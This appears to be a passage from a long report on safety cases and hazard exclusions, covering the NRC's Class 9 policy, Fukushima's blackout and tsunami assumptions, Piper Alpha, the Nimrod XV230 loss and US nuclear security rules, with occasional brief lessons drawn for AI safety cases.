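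The commissioners agreed and withdrew the 1971 proposal in the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, an interim policy statement that took effect on 13 June 1980. Their main reason was that the proposal excluded the accidents that, according to WASH-1400, dominated the risk. They also found the definition of Class 9 too imprecise to use. In *Class 9 Accident Analyses*, the NRC official Robert Tedesco (1981) sent the statement to the Tennessee Valley Authority and asked it to analyse Class 9 accidents for two reactors it was building.

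Reviews now had to include accident sequences that could melt the core, and to give roughly equal attention to the probability of a release and its consequences. They also had to cover causes outside the plant and identify the major uncertainties. An applicant could still conclude that the risk was low, but had to show how it reached that conclusion.

The commissioners did not reopen earlier decisions unless a plant had special circumstances. They also said they expected the new reviews to reach conclusions similar to the old ones. Two of them, Gilinsky and Bradford, disagreed with part of this passage. The prediction is awkward because nobody had yet done the new analyses.

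The NRC soon made a similar exclusion when it declined to consider design changes that would make a severe accident at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania less harmful, partly because it had issued a policy statement that existing designs were safe enough. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, an appeals court held that the policy statement was not adequate consideration of those changes.

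### Japan's exclusion of a long power failure

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Most plants use electric pumps to remove that heat. If the grid fails, diesel generators supply alternating current (AC), and batteries supply direct current (DC) for instruments and some valves. A station blackout is the loss of AC power from both the grid and the generators.

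Under a guideline that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission endorsed in 1990, a plant had to survive a short blackout but not a long one. According to an unofficial translation in the online discussion *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, the reason was that operators could expect to restore the transmission lines or repair the emergency equipment. In the United States, by contrast, the NRC had required every plant in 1988 to withstand a blackout for a set time, typically four or eight hours, after storms and other events had brought American plants close to one.

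Soon afterwards, a Japanese working group discussed whether to revise the guideline. According to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012), which describes the group's documents, officials serving the Nuclear Safety Commission asked the electricity companies in October 1992 to "write a composition" on why long blackouts needed no countermeasures. The group included a text by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, in its report, and the regulator required no new measures.

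Japan's parliament, the Diet, later set up an independent commission on the accident, known as NAIIC. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), treats the request as evidence of collusion. It attributes the request to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was the main regulator in 2011 but did not exist in 1992. Both accounts agree that a regulator decided on the exclusion and then asked the companies it regulated to supply the reasons. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence.

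### The tsunami estimates

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on waves that had reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, so a tsunami of either height would not have reached them.

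Government seismologists thought that a great tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch near Fukushima, which had no record of one. When TEPCO's engineers tried this assumption in 2008, they calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the site. Geologists had also found evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years.

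TEPCO's managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further instead of building defences against the higher wave. NAIIC later criticised the society's existing method because electricity companies had been improperly involved in developing it and NISA had accepted it without checking its validity. According to Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima*, company officials dismissed the 2008 result as "unrealistic", and TEPCO did not tell NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. TEPCO had planned to deliver a new assessment of the plant that October.

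NAIIC found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006, before the calculation, that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this but gave it no specific instructions.

### How the tsunami removed the power

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Several power lines ran to the plant, but they came from only two source stations, both of which the earthquake put out of action. The operating reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. At about 15:37, the tsunami flooded the site to 14 metres above sea level. It disabled generators, cooling pumps and the panels that distributed power, many of which were in the same low parts of the buildings.

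Units 1, 2 and 4 lost both AC and DC power. Unit 3 had battery power until 13 March. Unit 6 kept one generator running because it was cooled by air and, unlike the unit's other generators, did not need the seawater pumps. This generator helped to save Units 5 and 6.

The operators could not cool the other reactors or read most of their instruments. According to TEPCO's analysis, the core of Unit 1 was already being damaged at about 18:50, some three hours after the tsunami. Core damage followed at Unit 3 on 13 March and at Unit 2 on 14 March. The assumption that repairs would soon restore power did not account for the conditions repair crews would face. Workers had to cross a dark, debris-covered site with open manholes, amid repeated aftershocks. The accident forced about 150,000 people to leave their homes.

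The technical volume of *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 assessment by the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributes nuclear accidents to the loss of one or more of three safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. The automatic shutdown had brought the chain reaction under control, but without electricity the plant lost the ability to remove heat and then to confine radioactive material.

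NAIIC disputed part of the usual account. It thought the earthquake itself might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, and that one of the unit's emergency power supplies might have failed before the tsunami arrived. It accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami because a tsunami was easier to call unexpected. NAIIC could not settle the question without inspecting equipment inside the reactor buildings. If it was right, the earthquake defeated more of the safeguards than TEPCO admitted.

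### Why the exclusions were wrong

Both exclusions relied on little data about rare events. In 1971 there was little experience with large reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission offered no calculation in its place. At Fukushima, the original tsunami height came from a short written record, and the builders thought the area had minimal seismic activity. If a dangerous tsunami comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of at least one in 40 years of operation is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. Under the 2014 principles, a British plant must withstand natural events up to ten times rarer than that tsunami.

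The Japanese guideline also treated a long grid failure and a generator failure as independent events. For example, if the grid fails for a long period once in 50 years, and all the generators independently fail in one of every 1,000 such periods, a long blackout happens once in 50,000 years. If an earthquake also cuts the grid and floods the generators once in 1,000 years, long blackouts become about 50 times as frequent, and making the generators more reliable in ordinary use would hardly change that. Japanese planners made the same mistake about whole reactors. In his foreword to the IAEA report, the agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, writes that they had not considered a crisis in several reactors at one site.

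Three Mile Island had a different common cause. The emergency pumps worked, but the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and throttled its water supply. An analysis that counts pumps and assumes operators make correct decisions would miss this failure.

New evidence emerged in both countries, but no rule required anyone to revisit the exclusion. American staff began citing WASH-1400 but kept repeating the conclusion it undermined. In Japan, NISA asked operators to recheck their plants after new earthquake guidelines were issued in 2006. Final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO postponed its own to January 2016. An AI developer's inability argument needs a firmer rule for when it must be revisited, since a new model may overturn it within months.

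The people who made or defended the exclusions also had an interest in them. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted it. NAIIC found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Such interests affect which evidence people accept. According to NAIIC, TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, but when a probabilistic assessment might have supported new defences, it objected that the method was too uncertain. An exclusion can still be correct when the people making it have an interest in it, since the operator of an inland plant also saves money by leaving out tsunamis.

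### Preparing for accidents beyond the design basis

The defence of both exclusions is that nobody can design a plant to withstand everything. However high a sea wall is, a larger wave is always possible. Koji Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, argues that countermeasures for a loss of AC power and for a loss of all power should take account of how probable each is. An operator that acted on every alarming calculation would also spend money on false alarms, leaving less to guard against more likely accidents.

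The 2008 figure was less certain than it looks in hindsight, because it came from a trial calculation based on a view that seismologists disputed. In 2019, a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have been expected to foresee such a tsunami and shut down the plant. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) had judged the accident preventable, because the plant's design and regulation had both fallen behind international practice.

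These judgements are easier to reconcile than they appear. The court considered whether the executives had a duty to stop the reactors, but TEPCO had cheaper options, such as watertight doors or a generator and spare batteries on higher ground. These would have been worth having even if a 15-metre wave was quite unlikely. A regulator can demand such measures without first deciding who is right about the seismology.

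Japan had some plans for severe accidents before 2011, but the regulator left them to the operators' discretion. NAIIC found that the plans covered internal causes, such as operator error, but omitted earthquakes and tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the ordinary safety equipment it was supposed to back up. In 2013, Japan made measures against severe accidents compulsory.

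The rule that the US NRC adopted in 2019, like the severe accident analysis that ONR expects, starts from the loss of the safety function instead of the cause of that loss. Operators must plan for losing all AC power and, at the same time, the plant's normal supply of cooling water from a river or the sea. They must be able to keep the fuel cool and the containment intact, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with equipment from elsewhere.

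Operators still have to store the portable pumps and generators where a flood will not reach them. A draft of the 2019 rule would have required operators to protect this equipment against the flood and earthquake levels they had recalculated after Fukushima. A majority of the commissioners removed that requirement and left the NRC to deal with higher levels plant by plant.

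## Safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, and the failed one for the Nimrod aircraft

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. It had pumps and sprays to fight fires, valves to stop the flow of oil and gas, and living quarters where the crew could shelter. These safeguards did not save the platform when it caught fire on 6 July 1988, and 167 men died. Britain then began to require safety cases from offshore operators. In 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft to a fire. The engineers who compiled the aircraft's safety case had listed the hazard that caused the fire but never properly assessed it.

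### The safeguards on Piper Alpha

The first explosion came at 22:00 in the gas compression module. A pump had failed, and the night shift started the standby pump without knowing that maintenance on it was unfinished. According to JPT's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*, a fireball followed almost immediately, and its smoke enveloped the platform.

The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual. Occidental did this during diving work to protect the divers (IChemE, *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*). The official inquiry found that this practice was unique to Piper Alpha and that the company had continued it despite a recommendation to change it (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Someone had to go to the pumps and start them by hand, and the routes there were not protected from fire. The deluge system, which sprays water over equipment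 from fixed nozzles, depended on the same pumps.

Most of the men who died were in the living quarters. About 62 others escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping into the sea. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, their crews could see the fire but kept pumping oil and gas towards it because they did not feel entitled to stop production without instructions from shore. The large amount of fuel in the pipelines was the main reason the fire grew into a disaster.

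Occidental's managers had received reports that a large fire could threaten the platform's structure and would be "almost impossible to fight". Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, said in a 2018 speech that they had not accepted that such a fire would happen. They rejected fireproofing for the structure and isolation valves on the seabed as impractical, and relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited deluge system (The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). In effect, they excluded the worst fire and relied on safeguards that could not cope with it. The platform also had a permit system that was supposed to keep maintenance jobs from conflicting with other work. Managers took a lack of complaints about it as a sign that it was working.

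### From required equipment to a safety case

Cullen published his report in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations. One was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The department had overseen both production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

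Cullen also wanted to rely less on prescriptive rules, under which the government specifies equipment and inspectors check that it is there. Such rules are clear and easy to enforce, but they can miss dangers particular to one platform. For example, an inspector with a checklist could confirm that Piper Alpha had fire pumps without asking whether anyone could reach them during a fire. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to identify the major hazards of its own platform and show how it controls them, and it may not operate until the regulator accepts the case. The operator knows its platform best, but the regulator now has to judge an argument, which takes more skill than using a checklist.

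*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put this into law by requiring the operator to describe how it would protect people from fire, smoke and toxic gas while they waited on a damaged installation. The description had to cover a temporary refuge, the routes to and from it, and the means of evacuation. The refuge needed facilities for monitoring the accident and organising the evacuation from inside.

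The present law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, whose current version dates from 6 April 2026. The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before operation begins, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State jointly decide whether to accept the case. HSE's general guide to the regulations is L154, *Guidance on Regulations*.

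The operator must show that it has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident". The regulations define a major accident mainly by its consequences, for example a fire with significant potential to cause death or serious injury. The duty to identify hazards has no frequency cut-off like the one in nuclear fault analysis, so the safety case must cover even a rare fire. The operator then assesses the likelihood and consequences of each major accident and shows that it has suitable measures to control the risk. It may justify less protection against a rare fire than against a common one. The operator must also assume that people are on board when it decides whether an event counts as a major accident, so it cannot leave out a fire on the grounds that the platform is normally unoccupied.

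### Showing that a temporary refuge works

The operator first decides which parts of the installation are safety-critical. Under the 2015 regulations, these are the parts, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or that are meant to prevent or limit one. A temporary refuge qualifies because its purpose is to limit deaths. The operator must include it in a list of safety-critical elements before finishing the platform's design.

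The operator then writes a performance standard for the refuge. HSE's research summary *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* treats this as a duty and explains that the standard must cover heat stress as well as smoke, partly so that people inside can still make rational decisions about the accident. In industry practice, a performance standard usually states what the element must do, how reliably it must do it, and what conditions it must survive.

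In an invented example, a refuge has to protect the crew from smoke for one hour. Smoke leaks in through small gaps. If the air inside mixes well and the smoke outside stays equally dense, the concentration inside after *t* hours, as a fraction of the concentration outside, is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the leakage rate in air changes per hour. At a rate of 1, a volume of outside air equal to the volume of the refuge enters every hour. If people can tolerate 20% of the outside concentration, the leakage rate must be no higher than about 0.22. This turns the vague aim of a safe shelter into a number that somebody can check.

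The Energy Institute's *Guidance on integrity testing for offshore installation temporary refuges* (2017) provides a standard method for measuring air leakage and how easily gas or smoke could get in. Suppose that a refuge must keep the smoke concentration inside below 20% of that outside for an hour. When new, it leaks 0.15 air changes per hour, so the concentration would reach 14% after an hour and the refuge passes. Ten years later, worn door seals have raised the leakage rate to 0.35. The concentration would now reach 20% after 38 minutes, so the refuge fails even though its design hasn't changed.

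The operator needs different evidence to show reliability. The refuge has six dampers, flaps that close the ventilation ducts when detectors sense smoke. If each damper independently sticks open once in 200 demands, at least one will stay open in about 3% of emergencies. To support one in 200 with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 600 closures without a failure. Testing all six dampers every month gives 72 closures a year, so this would take more than eight years, even if the operator can treat the dampers as identical. Until then, it has to rely partly on records from similar dampers elsewhere.

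The refuge must also survive the accident. If one explosion in ten would bend a door frame enough to let in too much smoke, the refuge would fail in about 13% of emergencies that begin with an explosion. Most of those failures would involve the bent frame, which the monthly damper tests cannot reveal, so the operator would need blast calculations or trials on similar doors. Tests of the fire pumps on Piper Alpha would have had the same limitation, because an engine that starts in every test is no use in a fire if it is set to manual and nobody can reach it.

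HSE publishes separate guidance for other safeguards, including a 2010 offshore information sheet on testing water deluge systems and measuring their performance.

### Independent verification

An independent competent person, someone other than the operator's own responsible staff, must also check the refuge. According to HSE's *Verification*, this person, whom the regulations call the "verifier", provides assurance that safety-critical elements are suitable and remain so for the life of the installation.

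The verifier examines the refuge and its design documents, tests it where appropriate and checks work in progress. The verifier then gives the operator a written report of the findings and any recommended repairs. The operator must take appropriate action and record it, along with any reservations the verifier has about the list of safety-critical elements or the plan for checking them. If the safety case changes materially, the operator must refer the change to the verifier. These duties begin at the design stage and last as long as the installation exists.

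To count as independent, the verifier must not examine anything they have ever been responsible for, and must be sufficiently independent of the managers responsible for it. The operator still chooses the verifier, but must describe its selection criteria. A verifier who wants more work from the operator may hesitate to criticise it. The regulations require written reports, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

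### The evidence that safety cases reduced accidents

No accident on a British offshore installation since 1988 has killed as many people as Piper Alpha did, but this would not be very surprising even if safety cases had made no difference. By the end of 1988, Britain had produced oil or gas offshore for about 20 years and had had one accident of that size. At that rate, 1.7 such accidents would be expected in the 34 years since the 1992 regulations, and the chance of having none would be e^(−1.7), or about 18%. The rate is also very uncertain, since it comes from a single accident.

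Smaller events, such as gas leaks, are more common and would provide better statistics. But Britain introduced safety cases at around the same time as it moved offshore safety to HSE and adopted Cullen's other recommendations, so even a clear fall in leaks would not show how much was due to safety cases.

The argument for the offshore regime is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of its effect. Specialists in safety cases admit this. In 2020, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues were still asking, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, which research methods could show that safety cases work. They wanted to establish what people need from a safety case, work out how the method is supposed to meet that need, and find ways to measure whether it does.

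### The loss of the Nimrod

The most serious objection to safety cases is that people can produce a convincing document without making anything safer. The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, is the best-known example. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Afghanistan when its crew received a fire warning. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the fire was in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

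The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 after two years of work. According to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, reached a compartment next to a fuel tank and touched a hot-air duct there. The second most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling between two fuel pipes.

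The hazard had built up in stages as the manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that used its hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. If the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft malfunctioned. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which the Ministry of Defence created after the review, stresses the lack of a malfunction in *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on safety cases for military aircraft. An analyst who asked only which parts might break would have missed the overflow.

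### What the safety case contained

Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the danger of a fire at the hot duct as Hazard H73. It left H73 "Open", meaning it still needed work, and "Unclassified", meaning it had no risk rating. It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action (Army Technology).

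The MAA compares several statements in the safety case with the actual aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduced the risk in the compartment | Neither existed there |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | Some parts had gaps or no insulation, and some insulation was in poor condition |
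| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

A rough calculation would have shown that the leak estimate was too low. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year and each aircraft had 400 couplings, there would have been about four leaks a year even if the estimate applied to each coupling separately, but maintenance records showed many more.

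The Nimrod safety case failed both in excluding hazards and in demonstrating that safeguards worked. The low leak rate effectively excluded the fire by making it seem too unlikely to need more attention. The safety case counted the suppression system as a safeguard, but the system did not exist, so its probability of failure was 1. The MAA adds that claiming such strong protection can discourage people from examining the hazard further. The engineers also omitted the hazard of a valve just in front of the compartment that could release fuel during refuelling. Crews had already seen fuel come out of this valve and run back into the aircraft through joints and seals.

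### How the reviewers missed it

Several people had a duty to check this work. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and did not appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not reveal how many hazards it had left open and unclassified.

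Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the handover took place during "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". None of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. A mechanic who maintained the compartment could probably have told the engineers that it had no fire suppression.

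Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this turned the safety case into paperwork. A good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by Human Factors 101, cites the review's point that Piper Alpha could also have seemed safe the day before it exploded, judging only by past incidents. The Nimrod's record was not clean either, because part of the hot air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

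An offshore verifier would have been more likely to discover that the suppression system did not exist, because verification includes examining and testing the equipment. But the verifier works mainly from a list of safety-critical elements, so might not notice a hazard that nobody had identified, such as the overflow valve. QinetiQ was a separate company, but independence alone was not enough. Its staff also needed to read the reports and inspect an aircraft. Outside reviewers of an AI safety case likewise need time and access to check its claims.

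Similar problems had arisen in other industries. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen led another inquiry and heard that railway companies relied too much on consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations. One former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was done in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. HSE has also found safety cases in which operators made assertions without arguments, or never studied a major hazard because they had not identified it.

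### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. But he objected that their writers set out to show that an aircraft is safe, and so tend to find that it is. His main proposal was to rename them "Risk Cases" and define them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so that writers would start from the hazards and ask whether the controls are good enough. Nancy Leveson, whom *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, has similarly objected that people who have to argue for safety look for evidence that supports it.

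Haddon-Cave also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write the cases instead of outsourcing them to industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by one register of risks. The writers should concentrate on the most serious hazards, which might have prevented H73 from being overlooked among the Nimrod's many other unresolved hazards.

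These reforms have drawbacks. People who work with an aircraft every day know its faults, but they may be used to them. The Nimrod's earlier fuel leaks had caused little alarm, which Haddon-Cave called the "normalization of deviance". In-house writers therefore still need someone independent to challenge them. A short case is easier to read, but readers can miss its assumptions unless they can trace each claim to its evidence. Cullen's solution for railway safety cases was to keep the details elsewhere and state where to find them.

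The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected the other four, including his proposal to rename safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, also took up his criticisms and lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors on safety cases.

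*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have saved XV230 to support the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. His conclusion is plausible, because a competent engineer who inspected the compartment would have seen a hot duct near fuel pipes and no fire suppression. But it is a judgement about what would have happened to one aircraft, and it does not show how often organisations with tight budgets and ageing equipment will prepare safety cases properly.

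In *MASSC Issue 3*, the MAA tries to base the safety argument on what people actually do. For example, to show that crews get enough practice, the person responsible for the safety case needs a yearly plan with enough flying hours and records showing that the crews flew them. The manual includes a sample argument that flying orders are written to deal with the hazards. That argument assumes that someone has identified every credible hazard, and the MAA requires a separate justification for that assumption.

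## Deliberate attacks on nuclear plants

Nuclear plants also need protection against attackers who might try to steal or release radioactive material. Regulators decide which floods and equipment failures a plant must withstand largely by estimating how often they happen. This method does not work for attacks, because attackers choose when, where and how to strike. Governments instead specify an attacking force, and the operator must show that its protection would defeat that force.

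### Why frequency screening fails

Attackers study a plant's defences and look for gaps, whereas the frequency of floods does not depend on the defences. Suppose a plant has ten points where an attack could cause a release, and an attack would succeed 1% of the time at nine of them and 90% of the time at the tenth. If attackers chose at random, about 10% of attacks would succeed. Attackers who know the plant will choose the tenth point, and 90% of their attacks will succeed. The operator might have screened out that point because nobody had ever attacked it, but its lack of protection makes it attractive to attackers. Skilled people who try to misuse an AI model create the same problem.

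Attackers can also cause several failures at once. A calculation that treats two cooling systems as independent doesn't hold if someone can sabotage both on the same night. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, recalls that the first aircraft to hit the World Trade Center could have been an accident, but the second left little doubt that the crashes were deliberate. Two crashes there in one morning would have been an extraordinary coincidence if they were accidents, but hijackers could plan both.

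Past records don't help much either, because a group with no history of violence can decide to attack next month, whereas a river's behaviour usually changes slowly. ONR therefore does not use its numerical risk framework for security decisions. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) says that an "intelligent adversary" acts in a planned way that is "not amenable to numerical risk estimation".

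Nobody can reliably estimate how often attackers will come, but an operator can still estimate the probability that its guards will stop a particular attack. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment is central to security planning under Part 53, a new optional US licensing route for reactors. Such an assessment can show which equipment an attacker would need to disable.

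### How Britain separates safety from security

ONR's safety principles, including the 2026 draft, apply only to nuclear safety. Its inspectors judge security under a separate set, the Security Assessment Principles. An operator can leave deliberate attacks out of its safety case because it has to address them in its security case, and ONR assesses both.

ONR bases its security decisions on four factors: the government's current assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, the characteristics of the material and the site, and the harm an attack could cause. ONR considers likelihood only when judging the threat and the targets, and an operator must protect the plant even if the estimated frequency of attack is low.

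The safety and security cases overlap, and ONR expects them to interact where appropriate. A fire does similar damage whether a faulty cable or an intruder started it, so the safety case's evidence about fire barriers is useful for security too. But an intruder may also have turned off the sprinklers, which the safety case might assume are working. Safety and security can also conflict. For example, a locked door that delays intruders also delays an operator who has to reach a pump during an accident.

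### The design basis threat

The government specifies an attacking force, called the design basis threat. It sets out the attackers' numbers, skills and equipment, and whether someone inside the plant is helping them. The operator must show that its barriers, alarms and guards would defeat this force. The government is responsible for protecting against anything stronger. ONR allows a similar method for hazards with no usable frequency estimate, which is to use the maximum credible event.

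In the United States, the NRC sets the design basis threat. Power reactors must defend against sabotage that would release radioactive material, while certain fuel facilities must defend against theft or diversion of nuclear material. The NRC strengthened this standard after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) lists four security orders that the agency sent to operators in 2002 and 2003, the last of which revised the design basis threat. According to a press release reprinted in beSpacific's *NRC Approves Final Rule Amending Security Requirements*, the NRC then put similar requirements into a general rule after considering 12 factors that Congress had specified in 2005.

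The NRC publishes a general description of the threat but keeps the number of attackers and other details secret, because a real group could use them to work out how large a force it needs. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents independent experts from checking whether the threat is realistic.

Requiring plants to defend against a fixed threat can also create a cliff edge, where a slightly larger attack succeeds. If a plant must be able to defeat ten attackers and its guards can only just do so, eleven might overwhelm them even though the operator has fully met the requirement. A designer unsure of a flood estimate can build a higher sea wall, but attackers who learn of a security margin can bring more people.

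### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC tests plant security with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. Mock attackers try to reach equipment whose loss could cause a radioactive release, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and controllers supervise. The exercise tests whether alarms, barriers and people work together, which inspecting each separately would not show.

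The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. After the 2001 attacks it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the exercises at least once every three years. The law also requires that they simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable and that the NRC mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

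Until 2026, inspectors rated each mock attack exercise effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective rating meant that the plant's protective strategy had failed. According to *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by NRC staff, the agency recorded such a failure as a finding of "very low safety significance", and the operator had to correct the weaknesses. That finding seems mild for a failure to stop a mock attack, but the staff point out that pauses and simulated actions can distort the result.

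Published results can't show that a plant is secure. The NRC reports on the inspections to Congress each year, but the details of the threat are secret, so a reader cannot tell how difficult the exercises were. There are also few exercises. Suppose a plant's guards won two every three years for 24 years, or 16 in all. If real attacks resembled the exercises, this record would show with 95% confidence only that the guards would lose fewer than about one attack in six. With one exercise every three years, they would have eight wins, and the limit would be just under one in three.

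An exercise can reveal more than these figures suggest if it tests the guards' weakest point, because guards who defeat an attack there would probably defeat attacks elsewhere too. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on who chooses the scenario.

In April 2026, the NRC gave operators more control over that choice. Its staff had proposed two exercises in each three-yearly inspection, because a single one might end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners kept one exercise led by the NRC and one run by the operator under NRC observation. They also let operators help write the scenarios for the NRC's exercise and approved a new way for inspectors to describe the outcome, without the old ratings. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will only observe a single exercise conducted by the operator (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). It will also stop providing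 the mock attackers and the laser equipment.

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants better than the NRC and would make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target, and removing the ratings would encourage both sides to learn from the exercise instead of trying to win. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the agency will keep the power to review and approve scenarios, and that the revised security inspections need about half the previous resources.

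The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC is phasing out independent inspections that Congress required. Groom is probably right that plant staff know of weaknesses that outsiders would miss. But an operator has little reason to propose the scenario it is most likely to lose, especially if it also has to pay for the repairs. Dropping the ratings may make operators more open about failures, but it also makes repeated failures at a plant harder for Congress to notice.

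### The aircraft impact rule

In 2009, the NRC adopted a rule, *Aircraft impact assessment* (10 CFR 50.150), that requires the designer of a new reactor to assume that a large commercial aircraft hits the plant, regardless of how often such impacts are expected. The aircraft is a type used for long-distance flights and carries a typical load of fuel. The speed and angle of the impact must reflect what both experienced and inexperienced pilots could manage so close to the ground.

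The applicant must then show two things:

- the reactor core stays cooled, or the containment stays intact;
- the spent fuel stays cooled, or the pool that holds it keeps its integrity.

An applicant cannot avoid this duty by arguing that a crash is unlikely. It must build in features that preserve these functions with less reliance on operators, who might be injured or unable to reach the controls. The rule allows alternatives because a core that stays cool should not release much radioactive material, while an intact containment can hold what a damaged core releases, as it mostly did at Three Mile Island.

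The NRC classed the crash as an event beyond the design basis, so the applicant may use realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The applicant also doesn't have to submit the full analysis; its safety report only has to describe the protective features and explain how they meet the rule. The rule applies to new designs, not to the reactors already operating in 2009.

The aircraft requirement may soon lapse. In December 2025, following an executive order from President Trump, the NRC included it in a batch of regulations that would expire automatically. After critical comments from two states, an academic organisation and three private citizens, the NRC removed it from the batch in January 2026, but put it back in April. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) ends the requirement on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, for up to five years at a time. The NRC has promised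 a full analysis of costs and benefits first.

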